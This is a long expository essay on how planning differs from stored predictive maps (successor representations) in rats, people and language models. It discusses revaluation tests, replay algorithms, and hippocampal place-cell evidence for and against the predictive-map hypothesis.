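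Researchers who study language models have put more weight on control. The most careful definition is probably that of Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They criticise earlier work for treating the successful decoding of future words as planning, and ask the reader to consider a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A decoder could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the task requires no planning. For a model to count as planning, they require a representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

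- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output that word or concept at a later position, beyond the next one.
- Backward planning: it also causes the model to output a context that makes the word or concept fit.

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". If a representation of "accountant" makes it write "an" instead of "a" and then makes it write "accountant", both conditions hold. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A representation of "Austin" may already be active at the word "Texas", and deleting it may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" anyway, so this is forward planning only. The counting model presumably fails the backward condition, because it doesn't output 2 and 4 in order to reach 6.

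The forward condition corresponds to control over the end point. The backward condition extends control to the steps in between and adds something close to selection, since the model has to produce a context that suits the goal. Neither condition requires the model to have represented another option, and neither covers what happens when the goal or the environment changes. These omissions matter less in a study of single sentences than they would for an agent in a maze.

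Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, informally describe planning as selecting a future word in advance and generating the words that lead towards it. Their formal test requires a feature that promotes the future word. Suppressing that feature early on must also change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the future word from the output. If a feature promotes the word but has an effect only immediately before the word appears, they classify it as improvisation. They label some cases "can't say", for example when the word already appears in the prompt or when suppression turns the output into nonsense.

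This test is easier to pass than the backward condition, because the words in between only have to change and don't have to prepare for the future word. The counting model might even pass it. If one feature promotes even numbers in general, suppressing it would change the 2, change the 4 and remove the 6. (Nainani and colleagues would put the case under "can't say" if the feature promoted several of the coming numbers equally.)

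*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) comes closer to the four marks with a checklist for judging whether planning has emerged in agents trained by reinforcement learning. An SR could satisfy the items on probing, which test whether a decoder can recover consequences several steps ahead with a score well above a baseline. Other items test whether the agent extends several partial plans in parallel, and whether it revises a route that is infeasible or inferior. These correspond to alternatives, selection and responsiveness. The list also includes extending plans both forwards from the start and backwards from the target, but an agent could plan without this particular search method.

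### Why causal use is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen are right that decoding alone is too weak to show that an agent has a plan. In one of their tests, a decoder could often read which animal a model was about to mention, yet transplanting the activity from another prompt produced that prompt's animal less than 10 percent of the time. Showing that editing a decoded future changes what the agent does is not enough either, because a successor representation (SR) can also pass that test.

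Suppose the rat is at S again, with cheese worth 10 in A1 and 30 in B1. Its SR gives room B the higher value, so it turns into B. If a researcher erases the entry for B1 from the row for B, the value of B drops to zero and the rat turns into A. The erased entry represented a future place, and it had caused the rat both to go there and to make the earlier turn that made this possible. In the maze, that amounts to both forward and backward planning, although the rat had stored only predictions.

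The rat compares two rooms in this example, so it does select a single turn, but it doesn't select a course of action. The SR is calculated as if the rat will keep to its old policy after the turn. When the rat reaches B, it has to compare the end rooms again, because its choice at S didn't settle which way to go from there.

A prediction and a plan play different roles in behaviour. If a researcher strengthened the predictive entry for B1 instead of erasing it, the effect would depend on what the rat finds there. Cheese would make the rat more inclined to enter B, a shock would make it less inclined, and an empty B1 would change nothing. The entry is evidence about what a choice would lead to, so it affects behaviour only after the rat has multiplied it by the reward. If the researcher could instead write B1 into the rat's plan as the destination, the rat would set off for B1 in all three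 cases, at least until it reconsidered.

Even a real intention can cause the intended behaviour in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example of Donald Davidson's kind, in which someone intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the movement it represented, but he didn't shake intentionally. Similarly, an edit to a network's activity may produce the predicted behaviour by disturbing something else. An experimenter therefore needs to know both whether and how the representation affects later actions.

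### Hard cases

The commuter who walks to work every day without thinking about the route has the least claim to a plan. She walks by habit, without comparing routes or responding to a goal. This becomes obvious if she sets out for the dentist and ends up at the office. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a more serious version of this error in patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, who had trouble finding their way to new destinations and often went to familiar ones instead. The healthy commuter may still have planned at a coarser level. If she considered working from home that morning and decided against it, going to the office was part of a plan, and only the route was a habit.

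Now suppose that she compared several routes last night, chose one and memorised it as "left, second right, over the bridge". In the morning she recites the directions without any search. She still has a plan, because she selected the route for its outcome and it now determines where she turns. A plan is the product of planning and can outlast it. It is less clear whether she would respond to a change. If the bridge is closed and she starts looking for another crossing, she was using the directions to reach her goal. If she keeps walking towards the barrier because the next instruction is "over the bridge", she is only following a fixed sequence. And if a friend compared the routes and gave her the directions, she is carrying out a plan that she didn't make.

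An agent that uses generalized policy improvement has alternatives and selects among them, because it compares its stored policies at every step. It also responds to new goals, but it doesn't respond to a new wall until it has updated its stored predictions. It doesn't commit to a route, since it compares the policies again in the next state. Carvalho and colleagues describe an extension, the option keyboard, in which the agent adjusts its preferences from state to state. This lets it chain policies into more complicated courses of action, but only out of policies it already has.

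The default representation is harder to place. It comes from a theory called linear reinforcement learning, which Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, propose as a model of decision-making in the brain. The theory starts from the problem that the best action now depends on the best actions later. An exact planner has to solve for all of them together, and the SR avoids the problem by assuming that later choices follow the old policy. Piray and Daw instead give the agent a default policy, such as choosing at random, and subtract a cost from its reward that grows the further its choices depart from that default. With this change, the agent can calculate optimal values in one linear step:

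exp(v) = M P exp(r)

Here v contains the values of the states and r the rewards at the possible goals. P contains the probabilities of reaching each goal from each state. M is the default representation, which measures how close states are to one another under the default policy, taking the costs along the way into account. (This M is not the SR from earlier, though it plays a similar part.)

Because of the exponentials, the rat can find the best room without examining the branches one by one, even if it has hardly ever been there. Suppose the default is to choose at random, moving carries no penalty, and the rewards are 2 in A1, 10 in B2 and 0 in the other two end rooms. The value of room B is the logarithm of the average of e¹⁰ and e⁰, which is 9.3, close to the best outcome from B (10) and far from the average (5). The same calculation gives 1.4 for room A, so the rat turns into B with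 a probability of more than 99.9 percent.

Piray and Daw computed the default representation of a 100-square maze once and used it to find a route between every two squares. Every route was as short as the one from exhaustive search. When a new barrier changes the transitions, the agent has to correct M, but it can add a relatively simple term instead of relearning M. The failures of linear reinforcement learning show that it differs from ordinary search. Piray and Daw describe a task where one option leads to a gamble with even chances of +10 and −10, whatever the agent does next, and the other has a higher expected reward. The method wrongly takes the gamble because it first solves the problem as if the agent could choose the outcome. An agent that traced both options and averaged over chance would not make this mistake.

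This case also shows that a representation can support flexible choice even when the agent's future can't be decoded from it. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann and Cheng, 2023) explains that the default representation, unlike the SR, does not depend on what the agent does. With a random default, the row for S has the same value for all four end rooms, wherever the cheese is. The rat's destination therefore could not be decoded from this row, although the rat would use the row to reach almost any goal. The destination could be decoded only from activity that combined the row with the rewards.

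The last case is search distilled into weights. Suppose engineers run a slow search program on millions of mazes and train a network to reproduce its choices. Given a maze, the finished network outputs a good move almost immediately. Its weights may store answers, so that it matches the maze to a familiar kind of situation and outputs the move the search program would have chosen. In that case, only the search program compared alternatives, while the engineers were preparing the training data. Alternatively, the weights may store a map, and the network's activity may compare routes on this map whenever it is given a new goal. The spacetime attractor works this way. Its connections contain the structure of the environment, but it selects the route at decision time.

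Counting possible situations can help tell a plan from a prediction. A maze of 100 squares has only 9,900 pairs of a start and a different goal, and a network could easily store an answer for each. But if each of the 180 borders between neighbouring squares can be open or closed, there are 2¹⁸⁰ layouts, or about 10⁵⁴. No network can store answers for all of these, so one that does well on layouts it has never encountered must be computing something at decision time. It may still be following a rule of thumb, such as moving towards the goal and keeping to the left of walls, so the test needs to include many mazes in which simple rules fail.

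| Case | Alternatives | Selection | Control | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual walk to work | None | None today | Only by habit | None |
| Memorised directions | On the night before | On the night before | Yes | Only if she drops them when they stop working |
| Generalized policy improvement | Each action followed by a stored policy | Yes, at each step | No lasting route | To goals, but not to new walls |
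| Default representation | Combined in a weighted average | Yes, at each step | No lasting route | To goals, and to new walls after a correction |
| Distilled search, answers stored | Only in the search program | Only in the search program | No lasting route | Within the range of training |
| Spacetime attractor | Many routes at once | Yes | Yes | To goals, and to transitions in its connections |

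Alternatives and responsiveness are matters of degree. An agent that can choose between two stored routes is doing little more than lookup, while one that can assemble a new route from single steps is clearly searching. Some agents fall in between because they combine longer stored pieces, and no particular number of pieces separates lookup from search. Responsiveness can range from handling a few familiar goals to handling any goal and any arrangement of walls. Control is a sharper test, because when the rat reaches room A, either something it decided at S still determines which way it turns, or it works out the turn from scratch.

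## Changes that a stored predictive map absorbs and changes that it misses

In a familiar maze, a rat that looks up stored predictions and a rat that searches will usually take the same route, so an experimenter watching them learns little about which method each uses. Their routes may differ if the maze changes and the rats learn about the change without walking the whole route again. Experiments that use such changes are called revaluation tests, and they go back to the psychologist Edward Tolman's work with rats in mazes.

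### Three tests in the two-step maze

Suppose the rat in the two-step maze stores a separate SR row for each turn it can make at S. It still goes from A to A1 and from B to B1 with probability 0.9, and γ is still 0.9. The row for turning into A then has 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 for A1 and 0.081 for A2, and the row for turning into B has the same numbers for B1 and B2. If the food is worth 10 in A1 and 6 in B1, and there is none elsewhere, the turn into A is worth 7.29 and the turn into B is worth 4.374, so the rat turns into A. A searching rat assumes that it will take the best door in each room, so it gets 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for A and 4.86 for B, and also turns into A.

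In the reward test, the experimenter cuts the food in A1 to 2 and puts the rat directly into A1 so that it learns of the change. A rat with an SR keeps the same stored predictions but now multiplies 0.729 by 2, so the turn into A is worth only 1.458. On the next run, both this rat and the searching rat turn into B. A rat that had stored only a value for each turn would still go to A. This test can therefore show that a rat knows more than the values of its actions, but it can't distinguish an SR from search.

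In the policy test, the food in A1 and B1 is again worth 10 and 6, and the experimenter adds food worth 20 in B2, which the rat again discovers by being put there. The best policy is now to turn into B and take the door the rat rarely uses. But the SR is still based on the rat's old habits after the first turn, so it gives the turn into B a value of 4.374 + 0.081 × 20 = 5.994, and the rat still chooses A. Search gives the turn into B a value of 16.2. The food in B2 would have to be worth more than 36 for the SR rat to choose B, but only more than 10 for the searching rat.

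In the transition test, B2 is empty again and the experimenter swaps the passages beyond the middle rooms, so that A leads to B1 and B2, and B leads to A1 and A2. The rat learns this by starting several times in A and several times in B, but never at S. The rows for A and B adjust to the new layout, but the rows at S don't, because TD learning corrects a row only when the rat leaves that row's state. The turn into A still seems to be worth 7.29, so the rat turns into A and will probably end up in B1 with the smaller meal. The searching rat combines the old step from S to B with the new step from B to A1, and turns into B.

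Now suppose that a decoder at S reads which end room the rat expects to reach after the turn it is about to make.

| Test | SR rat turns into | Decoded end room | Searching rat turns into | Decoded end room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | A | A1 | A | A1 |
| Reward | B | B1 | B | B1 |
| Policy | A | A1 | B | B2 |
| Transition | A | A1 (wrong) | B | A1 |

In the reward test, the SR rat's decoded destination switches from A1 to B1 as soon as the food changes. The rat has only combined old predictions with a new reward, but the switch looks like a new plan. A decoder that read a single row for S, averaged over both turns, would keep showing A1 until the rat had gone to B several times. The policy test distinguishes the two rats. In the transition test, both decoders show A1, so an experimenter who decoded only the end room would find no difference between the rats. Decoding the middle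 room as well, or waiting to see where the rat ends up, would reveal the difference.

### How a stored map can catch up

An outdated SR can be updated before the rat next walks the route. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated three algorithms that update an SR in different ways.

SR-TD is the ordinary version, which corrects a row after each real step. Russek and colleagues tested it on grid versions of two of Tolman's tasks. In the latent learning task, the agent explored a maze without rewards and was then put repeatedly on a square that now contained a reward. From the start square, it immediately took the shortest path to the reward. An agent that learned only values, even with the ability to look one step ahead, had learned nothing about the route. In the detour task, a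 barrier blocked the usual path, and the agent experienced it only from the neighbouring square. Back at the start, SR-TD headed for the barrier, and it also failed a separate policy test.

SR-MB stores the probabilities of single steps, the matrix P, and recalculates M from them before each choice. In the two-step maze, P would record that B now leads to A1, so SR-MB would value the turn into B at 7.29 and pass the transition test. But P also reflects the rat's habits, not just the layout of the maze, so in the policy test SR-MB would still value B at 5.994 and choose A. It could avoid this by using the rewards to work out which door is best, but Russek and colleagues ruled that out because they assumed that the brain predicts future states first and brings in rewards only later.

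They also note that a simple recurrent network could do the calculation. Activity would start at the unit for the present state and spread to the units for likely next states, and each round of spreading would add the next term of the sum that defines M. SR-MB therefore does a lot of computation at decision time without searching through alternative routes, since it never evaluates taking a different door in B.

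SR-Dyna does its extra computation between choices. It is named after Dyna, Richard Sutton's method for learning from remembered or simulated steps as well as real ones. SR-Dyna keeps a row for every action in every state and remembers the steps it has taken. It draws steps from memory at random, favouring recent ones, and applies a TD update to each. In these updates it assumes that the next action will be the best one given the current rewards, even if it took a different action at the time.

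If the learning rate is 0.5, replaying each turn once would be enough to change the rat's choice in the two-step maze. In the transition test, the rat has learned from its time in B that the best door there leads to A1. When it replays its old memory of the step from S to B, it uses this new knowledge, so the target for A1 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the entry for A1 rises from 0 to 0.405. The entry for B1 falls by half, to 0.3645. The turn into B is now worth 0.405 × 10 + 0.3645 × 6 = 6.237. Replaying the step from S to A lowers the value of that turn from 7.29 to 6.075, so the rat will turn into B on its next run.

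In the policy test, one replay of the step from S to B raises the entry for B2 from 0.081 to 0.4455. This brings the value of turning into B to about 11.1, well above the 7.29 for A.

Larger mazes need far more replay, because a correction moves back only one step at a time and the steps are replayed in random order. Russek and colleagues gave SR-Dyna 10,000 replayed steps in their policy test. SR-Dyna passed all three tests with enough replay, but with too little it passed only the reward test, as SR-TD did. Sutton's original approach, which uses replay to update action values directly, also passed all three with enough replay, but with too little it failed even the reward test.

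| Algorithm | Work done at decision time | Reward test | Policy test | Transition test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored action values, no replay | Look up values | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| SR-TD | Multiply stored rows by rewards | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| SR-MB | Recalculate M for the old policy | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| SR-Dyna, little replay | Multiply stored rows by rewards | Passes | Fails | Fails |
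| SR-Dyna, enough replay | Multiply stored rows by rewards | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Full search | Compare alternative routes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### Tests with people

Ida Momennejad and colleagues tried these tests on people in 2017. In their first experiment, 58 participants watched two sequences of three pictures, one of which ended in a larger reward. They then saw only the middle and final pictures, after the researchers had swapped either the rewards at the end or the links from the middle pictures to the final ones. Either swap made the other starting picture the better one. When participants then rated which starting picture they preferred, their preferences shifted after both changes, but more after the reward change. When nothing had changed, their ratings stayed about the same, so forgetting doesn't explain the shifts.

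Full search should handle both changes equally well if people learn them equally well, but they may have learned new links more slowly than new rewards. To check this, the second experiment added a policy test, in which participants moved through the rooms of a castle and had to learn only about a new reward. If slower learning of links were the problem, people should have done as well on this test as on the reward test. They did worse, and about as badly as on the transition test.

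An SR updated only through direct experience doesn't fit either, because it predicts no adaptation in the policy and transition tests, and people adapted somewhat in both. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people probably combine an SR with something more flexible, possibly search at decision time or replay beforehand.

These experiments test each change only once or a few times per person, so they show little about how individuals combine the strategies. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, designed a game that tests people on every round. The 100 players chose one of two islands and then one of the two boats there, hoping for treasure. Between these trips, one of the four boats came to the player's home island and revealed whether it had treasure, so players learned about a boat without practising the route to it.

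A player who searches values an island by its better boat, so news about one boat matters mostly when the other is poor. If the player uses an SR instead, they value the island by the boats they usually pick there, so the news matters only if they have been picking that boat. Kahn and Daw found both effects. They changed the chances of treasure every 8 to 12 rounds. Some changes made the other island better but left the better boat on each island the same, so the old policy remained a good guide to choosing an island. Others reversed which boat was better. In the fitted model, the SR accounted for 0.60 of the combined influence of SR and search after the first kind of change and 0.34 after the second. People seem to search more when their usual choices have become a poor guide. A person who passes a revaluation test in an unstable environment might therefore fail the same test in a stable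 one.

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger experiment that found a different pattern. It tested 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers, in a virtual bar or apartment with four routes through ten states. Participants first learned the best route from the start, then discovered a change while starting from later states, and finally chose a route from the start again without feedback.

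Musial and colleagues found that the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment task were no more likely to change route after a transition change than in a control condition where the best route stayed the same. But they did as well in the policy test as in the reward test. An ordinary SR can't explain this, because it should fail the policy test. A search that learns rewards and transitions equally fast can't explain it either, because it should pass both the policy and transition tests.

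A rat with an SR for a random policy could pass the policy test. In the two-step maze, the SR's entry for each end room beyond a turn would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405. With a reward of 20 in B2, the turn into B would be worth 0.405 × 26 = 10.53 and the turn into A 4.05, so the rat would choose B. It would still fail the transition test, because the SR's rows at S would be out of date. Participants may have learned a map like this at the start of each condition, when the task made them take each of the four routes once.

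The main alternative to the random-policy SR is a search that learns new rewards quickly but new transitions slowly. Musial and colleagues consider the random-policy SR more likely, partly because it fitted the choices somewhat better. Across all participants, responses were also faster after transition changes (about 552 milliseconds) than after reward changes (about 599 milliseconds). This is hard to explain by search, because a search that noticed the new transitions should, if anything, take longer. In Momennejad and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, responses were slower after transition changes, which suggests that those participants did search. But Musial and colleagues considered both explanations only after the ones they had planned to test didn't fit, so a new experiment is needed. They suggest giving people more practice with the changed transitions in the later states,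 which should help a slow-learning searcher but not someone who relies on an SR.

Another option would be to choose rewards for which averaging leads to the wrong choice. If A1 contains a reward of 10, A2 contains nothing, and B1 and B2 contain 6 each, a random-policy SR gives values of 4.05 for A and 4.86 for B, so an agent using it picks B. An agent using search picks A, which is worth 8.1 if it then goes to A1.

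Heavy and light drinkers didn't clearly differ in their use of the SR-like strategy. But both groups adapted less to changes in reward in the bar than in the apartment, even though the layout and rules were the same. Musial and colleagues think both groups relied more on values learned by trial and error in the bar.

### Mazes that keep changing

Animals usually discover a blocked path by walking into it, and then they try again. *Predictive Maps in Rats and Humans for Spatial Navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) studied this with 9 rats in a real maze and 18 people in a virtual copy. The floor was a 10-by-10 grid of removable sections, with a hidden goal that never moved. The researchers removed and replaced sections to create 25 layouts. Each rat and person had ten trials on each layout, with 45 seconds per trial to reach the goal.

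They compared the routes with those of three simulated agents, which stored action values, used an SR, or searched a map of the maze. They made each agent follow the path that the rat or person had taken and calculated how likely the agent would have been to choose each step. The SR agent gave the best fit on 70 percent of the human trials and 60 percent of the rat trials. The layouts that were hard for people were also most similar to those that were hard for the SR agent. The searching agent reached the goal more often than either species on the first five trials of a layout. People's routes on early trials still shared some features with the searching agent's, which would be consistent with some use of search after a change.

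This is good evidence that an SR describes how rats and people behave over repeated attempts, but weaker evidence about what they do when they first learn of a change. By the third or fourth trial, an SR agent has walked through much of the new layout and corrected many rows of its SR. de Cothi and colleagues also saw both species take some nearly optimal routes on the first trial of a layout. The SR was the best of three candidates, so we don't know how well a mixture, or an SR with replay, would have done.

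How quickly the rows catch up depends on the learning rule. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, compared eligibility traces with the one-step TD update that most work on the SR assumes. An eligibility trace is a fading record of recently visited states that lets a new observation correct the predictions of all of them at once. More than 500 people responded to sequences of 1,500 stimuli, and their reaction times indicated which stimuli they expected. When people had seen S, then X, then T, they responded to T about 30 milliseconds faster the next time it followed S. A trace would produce this effect, but a one-step update would not, because it would link T only to X. The best-fitting model relied mostly on traces, and the researchers found no corresponding sign of one-step updating, though they don't rule it out.

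Traces would help a rat that walks the changed route from S, because one run would correct the row for S directly. They wouldn't help in a transition test, where the rat starts in A or B and has no recent record of having been at S. If the rat learned only through traces, replaying the single step from S to B would not be enough either. It would have to replay S, B and A1 in order, a route it has never walked. Recordings of place cells could show whether the hippocampus produces such sequences.

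### Interpreting a pass or a failure

Russek and colleagues repeated their simulations with a wide range of settings. Some settings made an algorithm fail a test it normally passed, but none made an algorithm pass a test it normally failed. So if a rat passes the transition test more often than chance would predict, it isn't relying on SR-TD alone. But it may not be searching either. SR-MB can pass the transition test, a random-policy SR can pass the policy test, and SR-Dyna can pass both.

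Failing a transition test can be stronger evidence against search than passing is for it, provided the rat knows about the change. Suppose a rat that starts in B goes straight to A1, which shows that it knows where the doors now lead, but still turns into A when it starts at S. If it had searched using that knowledge, it would have turned into B. Failure alone is much weaker evidence, because the rat may have forgotten the change or never noticed it. The experimenter therefore needs to check the rat's knowledge in the later rooms. It also helps if the same rat passes a reward test, since this makes inattention a less likely explanation.

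When a rat passes the test, the experimenter can investigate how it did so by varying when it has time to think. SR-Dyna needs time between learning about the change and making the choice, but can then choose quickly, whereas search needs time at the choice itself. Russek and colleagues suggest shortening the rest period or filling it with a distracting task and, separately, rushing the subject's choice. An agent that passes only after an undisturbed rest has probably updated stored predictions. One that passes without a rest but fails when hurried was probably searching.

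The maze has to be large enough for this to work. A replay event lasts a fraction of a second, and in the two-step maze a single replay of each turn can be enough to update the map, so SR-Dyna might finish updating during a short pause at the start. After that, a decoder at S would show the rat heading through B to A1, as it would for a rat that had just worked out the route.

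## The hippocampus: place cells, replay and the predictive map

A rat's choices in a maze are compatible with several mechanisms, so neuroscientists have also looked for the SR in the activity of place cells. Most of this work builds on *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017), which proposes that a place cell fires because the animal can expect to be in a particular place soon. Already being there is the extreme case of this expectation. The traditional view is that the cell fires because the animal is in that place now.

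### Rows and columns

The model assigns each cell to one state. While the rat is in state s, the cell for s′ fires at a rate proportional to M(s, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to s′ under the rat's policy. The rates of all the cells at one moment form a row of M. The rates of one cell across all the places the rat visits form a column, which an experimenter would plot as the cell's place field.

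In the two-step maze, the cell for A1 fires at its full rate in A1, at 81 percent of that rate in A, and at 66 percent at S. It is silent in the other rooms, because a run that passes through them never ends in A1. Its field therefore peaks in A1 and extends back along the rat's route there. A cell that signalled only the rat's present location would fire only in A1.

In an open room, the two views are hard to tell apart. A rat that wanders at random reaches nearby places sooner than distant ones, so the SR also gives each cell a round field that fades with distance. A test needs a setting where equally distant places differ in expected visits, such as a track along which the rat always runs in the same direction.

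Suppose the rat runs from left to right past positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and γ is 0.5. When it is at position 1, the row of M is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on, so the population's activity extends ahead of the rat. The cell for position 5 fires at 0.0625 when the rat is at position 1, at 0.125 when it is at position 2, and at 1 when it arrives at position 5. One step later the cell is silent, because the rat won't come back. The cell's field is skewed backwards, towards the side the rat comes from, because a cell that predicts a place has to start firing before the rat gets there.

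Mayank Mehta and colleagues had recorded this effect in 2000. Place fields on a track were roughly symmetrical at first and became skewed against the direction of travel after the rat had run the same way many times. In Stachenfeld and colleagues' simulation, fields were symmetrical if the rat was equally likely to move left or right, and skewed if it moved right 90 percent of the time. They also simulated cells whose firing fell off with distance, measured either in a straight line or along the shortest path around obstacles. Neither kind produced the skew, because distance is the same in both directions.

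### Barriers, communities and rewards

An SR field stops at a wall because the rat can't get quickly from one side to the other, even if the two sides are close together. When Alice Alvernhe and colleagues used a barrier to force rats to take a detour, fields near the barrier changed more than fields far from it. Stachenfeld and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a model where discounting keeps the change local and the best route stays the same in distant parts of the maze. The barrier results are weaker evidence for prediction than the skew, since fields based on shortest-path distance would also stop at the wall.

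The SR applies to any sequence of states, so Stachenfeld and colleagues also used it to explain an experiment with images. Anna Schapiro and colleagues had scanned people's brains while showing them a series of abstract images. The order came from a random walk on a network with several communities, which are groups of images with many links among themselves and few to other groups. Images from the same community began to evoke similar activity patterns in the hippocampus. The SR predicts this because images in one community tend to lead to the same images, so their rows are similar.

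The successor representation (SR) fits place-cell data less well near rewards. Stig Hollup and colleagues trained rats to swim round a ring-shaped pool until they reached a hidden platform. The segment with the platform contained the most place fields, and the segment just before it had the second most. The SR accounts for the raised activity near the platform, where the rats lingered, and for the extra fields on the approach. But it also predicts that fields near the platform are larger than those elsewhere, and the recorded fields were about the same size in both places. Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the SR an incomplete account of how reward affects place fields.

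Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki (2026), in *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*, address the crowding of place fields near rewards. Earlier models fixed the positions of the place cells in advance and learned an SR on top of them. Their model first builds the place cells from signals that the hippocampus receives from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, including signals from cells that are active just before or just after a reward. Place cells then cluster near the reward, as they do in real animals. This clustering presumably comes more from the reward signals than from prediction, so the model accounts for it by adding something to the SR.

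Reward affects an SR only through the policy, so place fields that are columns of M should also change slowly. After a rat discovers food in a new place, its fields should lag behind any plan it bases on the discovery.

### Predicted dots

People also show brain activity for what comes next when they have no route to choose. In *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex*, Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) showed 35 people four dots, A, B, C and D, in rapid succession, always in the same places and order. The participants only had to notice when the last dot came slightly late. After hundreds of repetitions, the researchers sometimes showed only one dot, such as B.

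The measurements came from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where each part of the visual field has its own patch of tissue. When dot B appeared alone, the patches for C and D became more active than the patch for A. The response fell off quickly for dots further ahead in the sequence. The fitted discount factor, γ, averaged 0.14, which gives the dot after next about a seventh of the weight of the next one.

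The main alternative to an SR was that any part of a familiar sequence reactivates the whole sequence, including the earlier parts. The SR fitted the V1 data better, though not by much (p = 0.028). A chain in which each dot evokes the next, with some loss at every link, would be indistinguishable from an SR in these data, because summing such a chain is one way to calculate M.

Ekman and colleagues trained a decoder to tell eight dot positions apart from hippocampal activity. The signal was faint, with 15 percent accuracy against 12.5 percent by chance, but it still favored later dots over earlier ones. People with stronger predictions in V1 were no better at the task. The experiment therefore shows that future states can be decoded even when there is nothing to plan, and it found no sign that people used them.

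### How spikes could teach an SR

TD learning needs an error signal that compares successive predictions, and nobody has shown that the hippocampus computes one. George, de Cothi and colleagues (2023) propose a substitute that combines two known effects in *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*. While a rat runs, its hippocampal activity rises and falls 8 to 10 times a second, a rhythm called theta. As the rat crosses a cell's field, the cell fires earlier and earlier in the cycle. Within a single cycle, the cells therefore fire in the order the rat passes their fields, from those just behind it to those just ahead.

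The other effect is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). A connection between two neurons grows stronger if the sending cell fires a few hundredths of a second before the receiving cell, and weaker if it fires just after. Place cells for locations that a rat visits seconds apart normally fire too far apart in time for this rule to apply, but during a theta sweep they fire close enough together.

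In a simulation with 50 place cells on a 5-metre loop, half an hour of running produced connections that closely matched an SR learned by TD (R² = 0.87). Without the sweeps, R² fell to 0.63 and learning was more than four times slower. Some of the simulated connections switched between exciting and inhibiting their targets, which real ones don't do, but George and colleagues suggest that additional inhibitory cells could solve this problem. So the hippocampus could plausibly learn an SR just from the rat moving about.

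### Doors that lock invisibly

A weakness of the barrier experiments as tests of the predictive map is that a new barrier closes a route but also adds a wall and changes how the rat moves. Place cells are known to respond to walls, running speed and direction. *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity* (Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment designed to change only the routes.

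They built four identical boxes in a square and joined neighbouring boxes with swing doors. Each door could be locked in one direction or both, and a locked door looked and felt like any other until a rat pushed it. When a bell rang at one of the boxes, the rat went there and searched the floor for scattered food for at least half a minute before the next bell. All the doors were open for the first two sessions of each recording day. In the next two, either one door was locked both ways or all four opened in one direction only. The day ended with all the doors open again.

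The five rats learned the changes quickly. Within the first quarter of a session they pushed less on the locked doors than on the open ones, and some of this avoidance persisted after the doors were unlocked. Their routes to the bell were good but not always the best.

If place fields are columns of M, locking a door should change the firing of cells with fields beside it. A cell for a spot just behind the door should fire a little when the rat is just in front of the door, since the rat may soon go through. Once the door is locked, the rat has to go round through the other boxes, so this firing should fade.

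Duvelle and colleagues recorded 261 place cells on days with one locked door and 161 on days with one-way doors, all from hippocampal area CA1. The cells' firing fields kept their positions, sizes and firing rates, even within 25 centimetres of a changed door. Only 13 of the 261 cells changed in a pattern that matched the locking, no more than the number that changed between two sessions with identical doors. A decoder that used firing maps from an open session estimated the rat's position about as well in a locked session as in an open one.

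This is the most direct evidence against the predictive map in CA1, because the rats knew about the doors but their place fields did not reflect this. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that the SR may fit place cells better when behaviour is repetitive and the policy more consistent, as on a track. Their rats spent most of the time wandering inside a box, and most of the comparisons used only these periods. If an SR has a short horizon, locking a door that the rat goes through once a minute hardly changes it. Most fields did stop at the doors even when the doors were open.

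A successor representation that covers only the next second or so could be consistent with the experiment's results, but it would be of little use for finding a detour through three other boxes.

### A longer horizon in the subiculum

*Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* (Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the longer predictions are found in the subiculum, the main output of the hippocampus. Signals pass through the hippocampus from an area called CA3 to CA1 and then to the subiculum. Many cells in the subiculum fire along walls or in corners, and researchers had treated these as separate types of cell with separate functions.

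The researchers used simulated place cells as features and learned successor features from the paths of real rats and mice. These animals tend to run along walls and pause in corners. An animal in one corner is often in the next one a few seconds later, so with a long enough horizon a single successor feature peaks in several corners. About 36 percent of the simulated cells met the criterion for wall cells, compared with 41 percent of the recorded ones. In a square box, 5 percent of simulated cells and 7 percent of recorded cells met the criterion for corner cells.

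Bennett and colleagues then found that the best-fitting γ was about 0.995 for the subiculum and about 0.9 for CA1. The model took roughly ten steps a second, so these values give horizons of about 20 seconds for the subiculum and one second for CA1. An SR learned from the animals' real paths fitted the subiculum better than one learned from random wandering, but there was no clear difference in CA1.

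Their comparison of field shifts near walls in the subiculum and CA1 is less convincing. In the subiculum, these fields shifted against the animals' main direction of travel, as expected from a predictive code (a correlation of −0.22 across 147 cells). The corresponding shift in CA1 was not significant (−0.11 across 105 cells). With samples of this size, two such correlations could easily come from regions that don't differ.

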